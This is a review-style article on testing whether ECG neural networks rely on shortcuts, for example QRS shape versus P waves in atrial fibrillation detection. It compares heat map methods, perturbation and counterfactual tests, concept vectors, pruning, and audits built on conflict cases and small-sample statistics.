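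Tall waves would light up on the heat map even if the network had learned nothing. If the gradients at the two points are independent random numbers from the same normal distribution, the R peak still gets the larger absolute score in 94% of cases. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially in sparse images such as handwritten digits on an empty background. An ECG is similarly sparse, with a few tall spikes on a tracing that otherwise stays close to zero.

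The scores also depend on which voltage counts as zero. Adding 1 mV to every voltage leaves the predictions unchanged if the network subtracts the resulting constant from its score. But gradient × input then gives 4.0 for the R peak and 2.2 for the P wave, so the R peak looks less than twice as important. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports that gradient × input fails this kind of test, and that adding SmoothGrad does not help because it inherits the weakness of the method it averages. Some ECG programs scale each recording to run from 0 to 1, so the lowest point of the tracing, often the bottom of the S wave, always gets a score of zero.

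Integrated gradients has the same bias when the baseline is a flat line. With a normal beat as the baseline, it gives the correct scores for the patient with atrial fibrillation: 0 at the unchanged R peak and −0.2 at the missing P wave. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, argue for a baseline of this kind, because no living heart produces a flat ECG and cardiologists look for deviations from a normal one. They trained a network on the ECGs of 54 people to recognize seven activities, from sitting to running. Their baseline was each person's resting ECG, shifted in time to match the recording as closely as possible. The QRS complexes scored low almost throughout, and the parts of the cycle around the P and T waves scored highest.

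Getnet and colleagues plausibly attribute this to exercise changing the P and T waves more than the QRS complex. However, their baseline also makes the QRS complex darker, because the method multiplies by the difference between the two recordings, which is small wherever they match. The same wave can thus be bright or dark depending on the baseline. Neither map is wrong, because one is measured against a flat line and the other against the person's recording at rest.

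Gradient × input maps can still be informative despite the amplitude effect. *Learning Periodic Patterns in ECG Signals Using TimesNet for Automated Cardiac Classification* used them to interpret a five-class network, and for myocardial infarction they mainly highlighted the ST segment and T wave. Voltage is low in these regions, so their high scores are better evidence that the network relies on them than equally high scores would be for the QRS complex.

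### Ninety networks and twelve methods

In *Signal or noise*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on a much larger scale, using 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients of the university hospital in Utrecht. From each ECG they took eight leads of the median beat, a single representative heartbeat that a computer program assembles from the whole recording. The labels came from the same program, with physicians' corrections where available.

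The researchers trained a separate network for each of nine diagnoses: normal (sinus) rhythm, atrial fibrillation, slow and fast sinus rhythm, first-degree AV block, right and left bundle branch block, low QRS voltage, and left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. They trained each one ten times from different random starting weights, which gave 90 networks. The mean AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. A median beat has no information about the time between beats, so the atrial fibrillation networks could not use an irregular rhythm.

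They applied the five methods above and seven related ones to the test set of 1,351 ECGs. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map. A third method combines integrated gradients with SmoothGrad. The other four, DeepLift, DeepLiftSHAP, GradientSHAP and Shapley sampling, compare the ECG with one or more reference inputs, as integrated gradients does.

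In their first experiment, Arends and colleagues compared the heat maps that different methods produced for the same network and ECG. Closely related methods sometimes agreed, with a correlation of 0.96 between GradientSHAP and the combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Correlations between different families of methods were all low. Saliency and gradient × input did not correlate, although they differ only in that gradient × input multiplies the gradients by the voltage. Arends and colleagues explain that this multiplication shifts the scores towards the prominent waves, as in the example with two points. It also reverses the sign wherever the voltage is negative, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

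The second experiment compared networks that differed only in their random seed. For most methods, the average correlation between the networks' heat maps was between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided Grad-CAM was the least consistent at 0.29 and SmoothGrad the most at 0.82. Even for normal rhythm, where one would expect only a few parts of the beat to be relevant, the average was 0.57.

Arends and colleagues count this inconsistency against the heat map methods, citing the principle that equivalent networks should get equal scores. Sundararajan and colleagues, who formulated the principle, apply it to networks whose outputs are equal for every input. Two networks with similar accuracy need not meet that condition, and one may rely on the P wave while the other uses the PR interval. The maps could then differ because the networks do, which Arends and colleagues also consider likely. Either way, a heat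 map from one trained network is weak evidence about what ECG networks in general rely on.

In the third experiment, Arends and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps each time. A map that explains what a network has learned should change completely once the learned weights are gone. All the correlations with the original maps fell quickly over the first three steps, and most ended near zero. Those for saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation fell more slowly and stayed above zero even when every weight was random. To limit computing time, the researchers tested only one network, for atrial fibrillation.

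Adebayo and colleagues, who introduced the test, got different results with images. Saliency and Grad-CAM passed, while the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the correlation dropped to zero almost at once when the scores kept their sign. It remained high when the sign was ignored, and the outline of a bird was still visible in maps from a largely random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that integrated gradients and several related methods respond to random weights when computed without multiplying by the input, so the outline must come from the image itself.

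Gradient × input may still be subject to the amplitude effect despite its near-zero correlation in the Utrecht result, because random weights can scramble the signs of the scores while the tallest waves keep the largest scores in magnitude. A heat map that shows only the magnitude of the scores would therefore have bright QRS complexes.

The fourth experiment tested whether the network depends on the highlighted voltages. For each method, Arends and colleagues took the 1% of voltages with the highest absolute scores, replaced them with values interpolated from their neighbours plus some noise, and measured the AUROC. They repeated this until they had altered 30% of the input. The table lists the final AUROC for five methods alongside the results with random weights.

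| Method | AUROC after altering 30% of the input | Correlation with the original map when all weights are random |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 | above zero |
| Saliency | about 0.65 | above zero |
| Gradient × input | about 0.65 | near zero |
| DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 | near zero |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 | near zero |

Most of the other methods ended at about 0.75. Altering the voltages that SmoothGrad ranked highest reduced the networks' performance to chance, but altering those that Grad-CAM ranked highest reduced it only slightly.

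SmoothGrad thus found the voltages that mattered most and gave the most consistent maps, yet its maps do not depend entirely on what the network has learned. These results are compatible if part of the map comes from the ECG itself. A program that marked the QRS complex in every ECG without using the network would produce identical maps for all ten seeds, a perfect correlation of 1, and random weights would not change them. If the networks did rely on the QRS complex, altering the marked voltages would sharply reduce their accuracy, so the program would also do well in the fourth experiment. Adebayo and colleagues make a similar point with an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network but produces pictures much like some saliency maps. Therefore, neither consistency across seeds nor a steep drop in accuracy proves that a map is faithful to the network.

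The drop in accuracy has a second possible cause. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that altering an input can produce something unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because a feature is missing. Arends and colleagues interpolated the missing values to reduce this problem, but the networks had still never seen beats with 30% of their voltages altered. The altered share is also much larger than the QRS complex, which takes up about a tenth of a beat. The resulting AUROC of 0.50 shows that the map included what the network needed, but it doesn't show which wave that was.

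### A test that Grad-CAM wins

Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite ranking in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*. Their network classified single-lead recordings of about eight seconds by whether they contained a premature beat from the atria or the ventricles. The dataset, Icentia11K, has a label for every beat, so the researchers could check whether the highest attribution scores fell on the abnormal ones. They compared eleven methods on recordings that the network had classified correctly with more than 90% confidence.

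Suh and colleagues compared the *n* points with the highest scores to the points covered by abnormal beats, where *n* is the number of points those beats covered. They divided the overlap between the two sets by their union. This ratio was 0.48 for Grad-CAM, 0.22 for integrated gradients and 0.11 for random scores. The single highest score fell on an abnormal beat in 70% of recordings for Grad-CAM and 68% for integrated gradients. When Suh and colleagues blanked out detail in short windows, in order of the windows' scores, the two methods had almost the same result, 0.888 and 0.885, compared with 0.004 for random scores.

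The two studies tested the methods on different tasks. Suh and colleagues asked which of several beats was abnormal, and a coarse map that covers a whole beat works well for that. The Utrecht study used a single beat as input, and the method had to find the important part of it. The Utrecht network also halved the length of the signal every two layers, so its deepest layers had very few positions to represent the whole beat. If the Grad-CAM maps came from those layers, they could not have separated a P wave from a QRS complex.

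The overlap score also assumes that a good network uses only the abnormal beat. But a beat is premature relative to the one before it, and a pause often follows. A network can reasonably use the neighbouring beats to measure these intervals, and a method that correctly showed this would lose points. Even so, the study supports using Grad-CAM to find a suspicious beat in a long recording, where a physician can quickly check the result, but not to identify which wave within the beat the network used.

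### What physicians make of the maps

Physicians may not be able to recognise a good heat map by eye, even though they know where the signs of many diagnoses should be. Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, tested nine methods on a network that measured intervals and amplitudes, where the relevant part of the ECG is known. Medical experts judged the maps by eye, and the researchers also altered the highlighted parts of the ECG and measured the effect on the network. The two assessments disagreed considerably. No method was best for every measurement, although some were clearly worse than others.

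If the experts prefer one map and the network's behaviour supports another, the experts may be favouring maps that match textbook descriptions. This is a serious problem for research on shortcuts, because an accurate map of a network that measures something in an unexpected way should look wrong, and an expert could reject it for that reason.

An earlier study, *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (Storås, Andersen and colleagues, 2023), trained a network to predict a patient's sex from a ten-second ECG, a task with no textbook sign. The network was 74% accurate. Two physicians, neither a cardiologist, examined Grad-CAM maps, including 15 for normal ECGs that the network had classified with the greatest certainty. They expected the maps to highlight the same part of every QRS complex, but the bright areas usually fell on different parts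 of successive beats. Neither could identify a feature from the maps, and their confidence in the network fell.

Hicks and colleagues had also used Grad-CAM on a network for predicting sex, and it highlighted the downslope of the R wave. Low resolution may explain why Storås and Andersen's team did not reproduce this. The last convolutional layer of the newer network had only five positions for ten seconds of ECG. The team took the maps from the layer before it, but these were still coarse, and they suggest that median beats would have given clearer ones. They attribute the physicians' poor impression to the heat maps rather than to the network.

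Of the maps for women, 93% were also dark, compared with 60% for men. The physicians suggested that the network had learned features of male ECGs and classified an ECG as female when those features were absent. Grad-CAM would show little in that case, because it leaves out negative evidence and cannot highlight a missing feature.

Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, studied a more urgent decision, whether a patient with chest pain has a blocked coronary artery. Three clinicians read 100 ECGs, first without heat maps and then with maps from a network about as accurate as they were. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the maps 0.96 for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness. They rated their confidence in the network's predictions higher, at 1.71, so that confidence cannot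 have come from the maps alone.

The clinicians noticed that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL even when other leads showed obvious ST-segment changes. The maps alone cannot show whether the network really relies more on these leads. Such reliance might even be sensible, because an infarction in the lower wall of the heart can cause opposite changes in aVL. Riek and colleagues instead suspect that the emphasis comes from the network's design, since its filters combine information from several leads.

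*Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025) reports that medical professionals preferred heat maps to counterfactual displays, which show how the ECG would have to change to alter the prediction, because heat maps corresponded more clearly to how they read ECGs. A recent review, *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that heat maps mostly reassure clinicians and rarely change what they do. This reassurance is a doubtful benefit if the map would look much the same for a network that relies on a shortcut.

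### From a bright region to a feature

Even a perfectly faithful heat map would not show what information the network uses from a highlighted region. Arends and colleagues point out that a highlighted T wave could mean that the network uses the wave's height, its shape, or the QT interval that ends there.

Suppose one network measures when the QRS complex occurs and another measures its width. Shifting the complex slightly in time changes the voltage most where the tracing is steepest, on the sides of the R wave. Widening the complex also changes the voltage mainly at its sides. Both networks must therefore respond to the same points, and a saliency map could highlight the sides of the R wave for either one. If the diagnosis is atrial fibrillation, the first network may be measuring the rhythm correctly while the second relies on a shortcut.

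In the study with the five-class network, the maps for myocardial infarction and for other ST-segment and T-wave changes highlighted the same parts of the signal, and the network often confused the two diagnoses. The maps are consistent with that confusion, but again they do not show whether the network used one feature for both diagnoses or different features in the same place.

A heat map also gives each voltage its own score, whereas many diagnoses depend on combinations. Arends and colleagues mention ST elevation in leads V2 and V3, which can be harmless by itself but suggests a lack of blood supply when it occurs with Q waves or opposite changes in other leads. A map may highlight all of these places without showing that the network's output depends on their combination.

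Arends and colleagues rank explanations on a scale from 0, a prediction with no explanation, to 5, an account like one an expert would give. Heat maps are at level 1 because they show only where something important may be. Level 2 requires showing how a change to the ECG would change the prediction, for example that a shorter PR interval makes the network more confident of normal rhythm. At level 3, the explanation names the feature in clinical terms. Confirming any of the four possible reasons for a bright QRS complex, including a shortcut, requires an explanation of at least level 2.

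Heat maps are useful for exploration. They can expose crude errors, such as a network that responds to the edge of the recording or to a stretch of noise, and they can suggest which wave to alter in a follow-up experiment. They are more informative when researchers compare them with maps from an untrained network and from networks trained from several random seeds, because anything that also appears without training cannot be something the network learned. *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals* follows part of this approach. The researchers put their Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps through standard sanity checks, and a cardiologist with expertise in the syndrome reviewed them. In Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra electrical connection activates part of the ventricles early and slurs the start of the QRS complex.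 A good map for this diagnosis should therefore highlight the QRS complex, but the same highlighting would appear if the network used only the complex's overall width and ignored the slurred start.

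## Tests that change the signal or the test cases

Researchers get stronger evidence than a heat map can give by changing the ECG in a known way and measuring the effect, examining the network's internal units, or selecting patients whose diagnosis differs from the one the suspected shortcut would predict.

| Test | Input | Procedure | Output | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave removal | Labelled ECGs | Flatten one wave in every beat | Loss of accuracy | The altered ECG is unnatural |
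| Timing only | R-peak times | Give every beat the same shape | Accuracy from rhythm | The chosen shape may suggest a diagnosis |
| Shape only | A median beat | Discard the time between beats | Accuracy from shape | Shape still reveals the heart rate |
| Counterfactual ECG | One ECG and a target prediction | Alter the ECG until the prediction changes | The features that changed | Features that occur together change together |
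| Concept test | ECGs with and without a named feature | Locate the feature inside the network | Whether it raises or lowers the score | A correlated feature gives the same result |
| Pruning | A trained network | Delete all but the most relevant units | Accuracy of the remainder | One unit may mix several features |
| Conflict cases | ECGs where feature and diagnosis disagree | Score each group separately | Error rate in each group | Such ECGs are rare |

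### Removing one wave

The most direct test is to flatten one wave and measure how much worse the network performs. Hicks and colleagues replaced the wave in each lead with a straight line from its start to its end. Flattening the P wave raised the average error of their PR-interval network from 2.7 ms to 33 ms, while flattening the T wave, which lies outside the PR interval, raised it only to 3.8 ms.

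Accuracy could also fall simply because the signal is damaged, so Mishra, Adam and colleagues (2026) included a control when they tested an AF network in *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*. They blanked the same part of every beat in all twelve leads and, as the control, blanked stretches of the same total length at random positions. The test used 20,000 ECGs, 1,308 of which showed AF.

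| Blanked part | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.975 | 87% |
| Interval where the P wave would fall | 0.707 | 20% |
| QRS complex | 0.726 | 6% |
| T wave | 0.956 | 61% |
| Random positions | 0.962 | 76% |

Blanking the P-wave interval reduced the AUROC about twenty times as much as blanking at random. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the network depends on the two signs that define AF clinically, atrial activity and irregular rhythm. The QRS result is weaker evidence for this than the P-wave result, because blanking the complex removes its shape along with the R peaks. This could cause both a network that measured the rhythm and one that used QRS width as a shortcut to fail. The blanks also mark where each QRS complex was, so the signal retains some timing information.

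Removing a wave also requires locating it. *Deep learning based ECG segmentation for delineation of diverse arrhythmias* (2023) explains that programs for locating P waves perform worse in AF, where there are none, and in AV block, where P waves and QRS complexes can follow separate rhythms. Mishra and colleagues instead blanked a fixed interval before each R peak, which is sensible for AF but would miss many P waves in complete AV block.

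### When a blank looks like a finding

The results of Hicks and colleagues suggest that flattening a wave does more than withhold information. It also produces a beat unlike anything in the training data, and their networks' errors on such beats were larger than those from guessing the population average for every person. Without the P wave, the PR network's mean error was 33 ms, compared with 17.6 ms for guessing the average PR interval. Without the T wave, the QT network's error was 47 ms, compared with 21.7 ms for guessing the average QT interval.

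*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be in photographs. They replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant, and the accuracy of a network trained on intact images fell from 77% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 64%, so most of the useful information had survived, and the first network had failed mainly because the altered images were unfamiliar.

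Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found that replacing parts of a signal affected some classes much more than others. They suggest that networks learn to associate certain fill values, such as zero, with one class. In an ECG, blanking out the P wave can also imitate a diagnosis, because a flat line in its place is itself a sign of AF.

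This makes the P-wave result of Mishra and colleagues harder to interpret. If their network relied on the absence of P waves, a flat interval should make healthy ECGs look like AF, while ECGs with AF should still look like AF. Specificity should then fall and sensitivity should change little, but sensitivity fell from 87% to 20%. The network may have been using the fibrillatory waves, which flattening the interval removed.

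Another possibility is that the blank resembled a P wave. Mishra and colleagues scaled each recording so that its 1st and 99th percentiles became −1 and 1, then filled the blanks with zero. If those percentiles were −0.4 mV and 1.0 mV, zero would correspond to 0.3 mV, and a small plateau about as high as a large P wave would precede every QRS complex. Blanks at random positions would not reproduce this pattern. Blanking the T wave also puts a plateau at a fixed place in every beat, and it had little effect on the AUROC. This shows that regular plateaus alone are not very harmful, but a plateau after the QRS complex does not resemble a P wave.

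To guard against such effects, researchers can join the ends of the gap with a line, as Hicks and colleagues did, which avoids a sudden step. They can also blank an equally long stretch at a fixed place elsewhere in the beat, and they can report sensitivity and specificity separately.

They can also include blanks in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends this after experiments in which inputs with missing parts disrupted language models much less if the training data had included similar inputs. Mishra and colleagues trained their network with simulated electrode failures and missing leads, which may be why random blanks affected its performance so little.

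Retraining a network on the altered ECGs, as Hooker and colleagues did with images, tests what a network can learn from the remaining signal rather than what the original network uses. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that the retrained network is a different model, so findings about it may not apply to the original. For example, a network retrained without QRS complexes could learn to use P waves that the original ignored. Comparing the two networks is still useful for studying shortcuts. If the original fails without the QRS complex but a retrained network does well, the rest of the ECG contains enough information for the diagnosis, and the original either did not use it or was disrupted by the blanked section.

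### Separating rhythm from shape

Researchers isolate rhythm by reducing an ECG to the times of its R peaks. Training a new network on these times shows how well rhythm alone predicts the diagnosis. They can test how much an existing network uses rhythm by giving it ECGs with the same standard beat drawn at every R peak. *Using Deep Networks for Scientific Discovery in Physiological Signals* (2020) compares AF models given R-peak timing features, P-wave features, or both.

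The test should include standard beats both with and without a P wave, because a P wave is evidence against AF and its absence is evidence for it. Errors in locating the R peaks can make a regular rhythm look irregular. *Heart rhythm characterization through induced physiological variables* shifts R peaks by up to 100 ms and deletes up to 30% of the beats to test how such errors affect a method that uses only RR intervals.

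The opposite test keeps the shape and removes the rhythm by using a median beat. The Utrecht networks for AF still reached an AUROC above 0.95 with this input. But a median beat can still contain information about timing. From a single beat, the network of Hicks and colleagues estimated the heart rate with an average error of 1.6 beats per minute, compared with 8.6 for always guessing the average. A network could therefore still use a shortcut based on heart rate in this test, but not one based on irregularity. Combining beats also suppresses fibrillatory waves, since they differ from beat to beat, so the test may underestimate a network that uses them. Spacing the original beats evenly would preserve the waves, but the experimenter would have to stretch or cut the baseline between them.

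### Counterfactual ECGs

The tests so far start with a change and measure the prediction. A counterfactual ECG starts with the desired prediction and searches for a change that produces it. Jang, Song and Jo (2025), in *CoFE*, use a generator *G*, a network that turns a list of numbers *w* into a twelve-lead ECG. They trained it on 300,000 real ECGs, together with a second network that tried to distinguish real recordings from generated ones. An encoder finds the *w* that best reproduces a patient's ECG. The program then changes *w* in small steps:

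*w* ← *w* − η∇CE(*f*(*G*(*w*)), *Y*)

Here *f* is the network being tested, *Y* the target diagnosis, CE the cross-entropy loss and η the step size. Changing *w* should keep the result close to a real ECG, whereas changing individual voltages could produce a meaningless pattern that happens to alter the prediction.

Jang and colleagues applied this to 1,000 ECGs. As the predicted probability of AF rose, the average height of the P wave fell from 0.09 to 0.04 mV and the variability of the RR intervals rose from 46 to 85 ms. For a network that estimates blood potassium, higher estimates came with taller T waves and a QRS complex that widened from 96 to 122 ms, both known effects of excess potassium. *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework* (Jang, Jo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method, called GCX, and checks it on six networks that each measured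 one feature, such as the height of the T wave or the length of the PR interval. The counterfactuals for each network changed that feature in the expected direction.

These results show that the networks respond to medically sensible changes, but not that each change was necessary. The generator learned from patients in whom lost P waves and irregular rhythm usually occur together. If an AF network used only the rhythm, moving *w* towards an irregular rhythm might also shrink the P waves, and the counterfactual would wrongly suggest that the network uses both. The formula above also does not penalize unnecessary changes. To separate the features, an experimenter has to vary one of them alone, for instance by lengthening the PR interval in steps. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes this approach as a way to find where a model fails.

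Some counterfactuals are hard to interpret. In an example from *ExECG* (2026), the predicted probability of AF rose from 0.0005 to 0.77, but peak heights also became more variable, which is not a sign of AF. The network might use this variability as a shortcut, or it might be an artifact of the generator. The search for a counterfactual can also fail. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), which starts from real ECGs of the target class, reports that 98.9% of its counterfactuals for myocardial infarction changed the prediction as intended, but only 13.2% of those for hypertrophy did.

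Jang, Jo and colleagues list as a limitation that counterfactuals may contradict medical knowledge if the network relies on artefacts in the data. Such contradictions make counterfactuals useful for finding shortcuts, but only if the generator can reproduce the artefact, and one trained on clean recordings may not be able to.

### Testing for named concepts

A concept test asks whether a network uses a feature that physicians can name, such as a QRS complex longer than 120 ms. Wagner and colleagues first collected ECGs with the feature and random ones without it. They recorded the activity of one hidden layer for each ECG and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction in which this classifier separates them is the concept vector *v*. They then calculated whether a small step along *v* would raise the score for a diagnosis:

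concept score = share of ECGs with the diagnosis for which ∇*S*(*a*) · *v* > 0

where *a* is the layer's activity and *S* the score that the rest of the network computes from it. A value near 1 means that the concept consistently raises the score, a value near 0 that it lowers it, and 0.5 that it has no consistent effect.

The team trained ten networks with a shallow design and ten with a deep one, and fitted ten concept vectors for each layer of each network. They interpreted a result only if the linear classifier was more than 70% accurate, the middle half of the 100 concept scores spanned less than 0.25, and that range excluded 0.5. They also averaged saliency maps over the 100 ECGs with the strongest predictions for each diagnosis. The infarctions in the table are old.

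| Diagnosis | Concept | Brightest parts of the averaged saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | R wave in V5 plus S wave in V1 above 3.5 mV | R peaks in V5, V1 and V6 |
| Left bundle branch block | QRS complex longer than 120 ms | R peak in V1 |
| Anterior infarction | Pathological Q waves | Start of the QRS complex to the R peak in V1 and V2 |
| Inferior infarction | Pathological Q waves | Q waves in aVL, II, aVF and III |

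For all four diagnoses, the matching concept raised the score in every layer shown and in both designs. Wide QRS complexes and pathological Q waves also lowered the score for a normal ECG. High voltages did not consistently lower it, which makes sense because many healthy people meet the voltage criterion. For bundle branch block, the concept test also indicates that the networks use the width of the QRS complex, which cannot be determined from a bright R peak in a heatmap.

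Wagner and colleagues chose saliency after another test with known answers. They trained networks to measure the height of the P, R or T wave and examined which wave each heat map method highlighted. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation gave the R peak the highest scores even when the network was measuring a different wave. The highest score should fall on the wave being measured, even if the network also uses the R peak to locate that wave. Only saliency met this condition in all six experiments.

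All three diagnostic concepts describe the QRS complex, which a cardiologist would also examine for these four diagnoses. The results therefore support legitimate use of the complex and provide little evidence about shortcuts. A test for shortcuts would apply the concept of a wide QRS complex to a diagnosis that does not require one. Even then, the concept vector could partly represent features that accompany a wide complex, such as the ST-segment changes of bundle branch block.

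Wagner and colleagues did find that factors outside the textbook criteria affected the scores. Age over 75 raised the scores for several diseases, and female sex raised the score for a normal ECG. Both factors are correlated with the labels in PTB-XL, the only dataset the study used. A network can therefore use a patient's sex as evidence of health even when sex is not an input.

### Reducing a network to 25 units

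Pruning deletes parts of a network to test which ones its performance depends on. In *Distilling knowledge from AI models used to detect heart conditions*, Wolff, Ammar and Demler (2026) distilled an existing ECG model by training a second network to reproduce its outputs. The second network detected AF with an AUROC of 0.96. They traced its predictions back through the layers, ranked the units by average relevance for AF, and kept only the top 25 in the last layer, less than 0.5% of the total. The AUROC rose by 0.01.

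The result shows that 25 units are sufficient, but other sets of 25 might work equally well. It does not show how simple the evidence for AF is, because each unit in the last layer can combine information from all earlier layers. When a clinical expert examined the units, those in the lower layers corresponded to particular waves, while intermediate units often mixed several medical concepts. If one unit responds to both irregular rhythm and QRS width, deleting it cannot show which feature the network needed. The findings apply to the distilled network, and the original may have reached similar outputs in another way.

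### Auditing with conflict cases

A conflict case is an ECG in which the suspected shortcut and the diagnosis disagree. It requires no artificial change to the signal. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 ECGs, and a network has learned only the rule "irregular means AF":

| | Irregular rhythm | Regular rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| AF | 90, all correct | 10, all wrong |
| No AF | 45, all wrong | 855, all correct |

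The rule correctly classifies 945 of the 1,000 ECGs (94.5% accuracy), including 90 of the 100 from patients with AF (90% sensitivity) and 855 of the 900 from patients without it (95% specificity). It scores well overall but misclassifies all 55 conflict cases.

A second network might miss 10% of AF and wrongly flag 5% of the other ECGs, whatever the rhythm. It would have the same accuracy, sensitivity and specificity as the rule, but make only about three errors among the conflict cases. Scoring the four groups separately would reveal this difference.

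The ventricles can beat regularly during AF. In AF with complete heart block, no impulses from the atria reach the ventricles, which beat slowly and regularly on their own. A ventricular pacemaker can also impose a regular rhythm while the atria fibrillate. *R-R Interval Histogram-Based Deep Learning for 3-Class Atrial Fibrillation Screening* excludes paced rhythms from the training and validation of a model that uses only RR intervals, because pacing can alter the irregularity the model depends on. This exclusion is reasonable for development, but it removes some of the most informative cases for an audit.

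In the opposite group, frequent premature beats make the rhythm irregular without AF. *Premature Beats Rejection Strategy on Paroxysmal Atrial Fibrillation Detection* addresses the false alarms that other rhythm disorders cause. Second-degree AV block, in which some impulses fail to reach the ventricles, and the normal variation of heart rate with breathing can also make the rhythm irregular.

Real conflict cases often differ from other ECGs in more than one way. Ventricular pacing widens the QRS complex and may leave visible spikes, which can also act as a shortcut. If a network misses AF in paced patients, the regular rhythm may not be the reason. A fair audit would include paced patients without AF and test whether the network can distinguish them from paced patients with AF.

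Labelling errors are another problem because they can make up a large share of the small groups. If annotators mistakenly labelled 1% of the 855 regular ECGs without AF as AF, about nine false cases would join the ten real ones. Mishra and colleagues found a severe example in a test database that coded 7,615 ECGs as atrial flutter, a related but more organised rhythm disorder, and none as AF. Their network gave these ECGs a median AF probability of 0.992, compared with 0.199 and 0.004 for ECGs labelled as flutter in two other databases. The suspicious ECGs accounted for 88% of all false positives in that test collection. Mishra and colleagues removed them from the evaluation because many were probably AF with the wrong code.

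### How few conflict cases a test set holds

In the example, the AF group with a regular rhythm contains only ten ECGs. If a network classifies eight of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that group is 49% to 94% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. That result is compatible with both guessing and near-perfect performance. Even if the network gets all ten wrong, its true accuracy could be as high as 28%. An accuracy of 94.5% on the whole test set has a much narrower interval, 93% to 96%, but accuracy on the important cases remains very uncertain.

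Public collections also contain few ECGs that show AF with a regular rhythm. Jang, Jo and colleagues counted 1,514 ECGs with AF in PTB-XL, so the usual test set, a tenth of the collection, holds about 150. If one in ten of those had a regular rhythm, as in the example, the audit would have only 15 ECGs. Estimating an accuracy of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 such ECGs. At ten such cases per 1,000 ECGs, researchers would have to collect 25,000 unselected ECGs, or search a hospital archive for patients with both AF and a pacemaker or heart block.

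Several recordings from the same patient add less information than their number suggests. The MIT-BIH database provided Mishra and colleagues with 757 ten-second windows of AF, but these came from only seven patients. If *m* windows come from each patient and their results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If windows from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, 100 windows from five patients provide only about as much information as 10 independent windows. Mishra and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole patients where they could identify them. For a database with 1,435 recordings from 105 patients, resampling by recording would have made the interval about half as wide as it should be.

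They also report that a small sample misled them. In an early analysis of 280 ECGs, 17 with AF, their network did better with lead aVF alone than with lead II alone. In 64,529 ECGs, lead II did better, with an AUROC of 0.968 compared with 0.911 for aVF.

Small groups also make it hard to choose the better network. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared methods for correcting shortcuts in image networks and found that the choice of model and settings became unreliable when conflict cases were scarce in the validation data as well. With ten conflict cases, one ECG changes the measured accuracy by ten percentage points, which can easily exceed the real difference between two networks.

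## Atrial fibrillation: do networks use rhythm, P waves or QRS shape?

The most direct claim that ECG networks use the QRS complex as a shortcut concerns atrial fibrillation (AF). This claim is hard to test because a network can also use the R peaks legitimately, to measure the irregular rhythm. A network takes a shortcut if it treats every irregular rhythm as AF or relies on the shape of the QRS complex.

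### One activation map and 28 pairs of diagnoses

Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common convolutional network, on CPSC2018, a public collection of Chinese ECGs with nine diagnostic categories. They then drew a class activation map for one AF recording in lead II. The map highlighted the QRS complexes and was mostly dark where P waves or fibrillatory waves would appear. Xu and colleagues call this "clear evidence" of simplicity bias.

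A single activation map is weak evidence, and this one can't show whether the network uses P waves. The recording showed AF, so it contained no P waves, and a network that had learned to treat a P wave as evidence against AF would have had nothing to highlight. Researchers need recordings with P waves to test this. The dark fibrillatory waves are more informative because they were present, but a network that recognised AF by its rhythm would not need them.

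In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues trained 28 classifiers, one for every pair among eight of the nine categories, with equal numbers of ECGs per category. The classifiers rarely confused a normal ECG with a rhythm disorder. They made more errors when distinguishing two rhythm disorders, or two disorders that change the shape of the waves. Xu and colleagues conclude that the networks had not learned the subtle waves that distinguish similar conditions.

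The errors fit that explanation, but some pairs are also harder to distinguish than others. A network that ignored P waves would confuse AF with frequent premature beats because both make the rhythm irregular, but so would a network that used P waves and could not detect them in a noisy recording. The experiment does not include an estimate of how well cardiologists or an optimal classifier would do on the same pairs. Hermann and colleagues measure bias as how much more a network relies on a feature than the optimal classifier does. By that standard, the experiment cannot distinguish a biased network from a difficult task.

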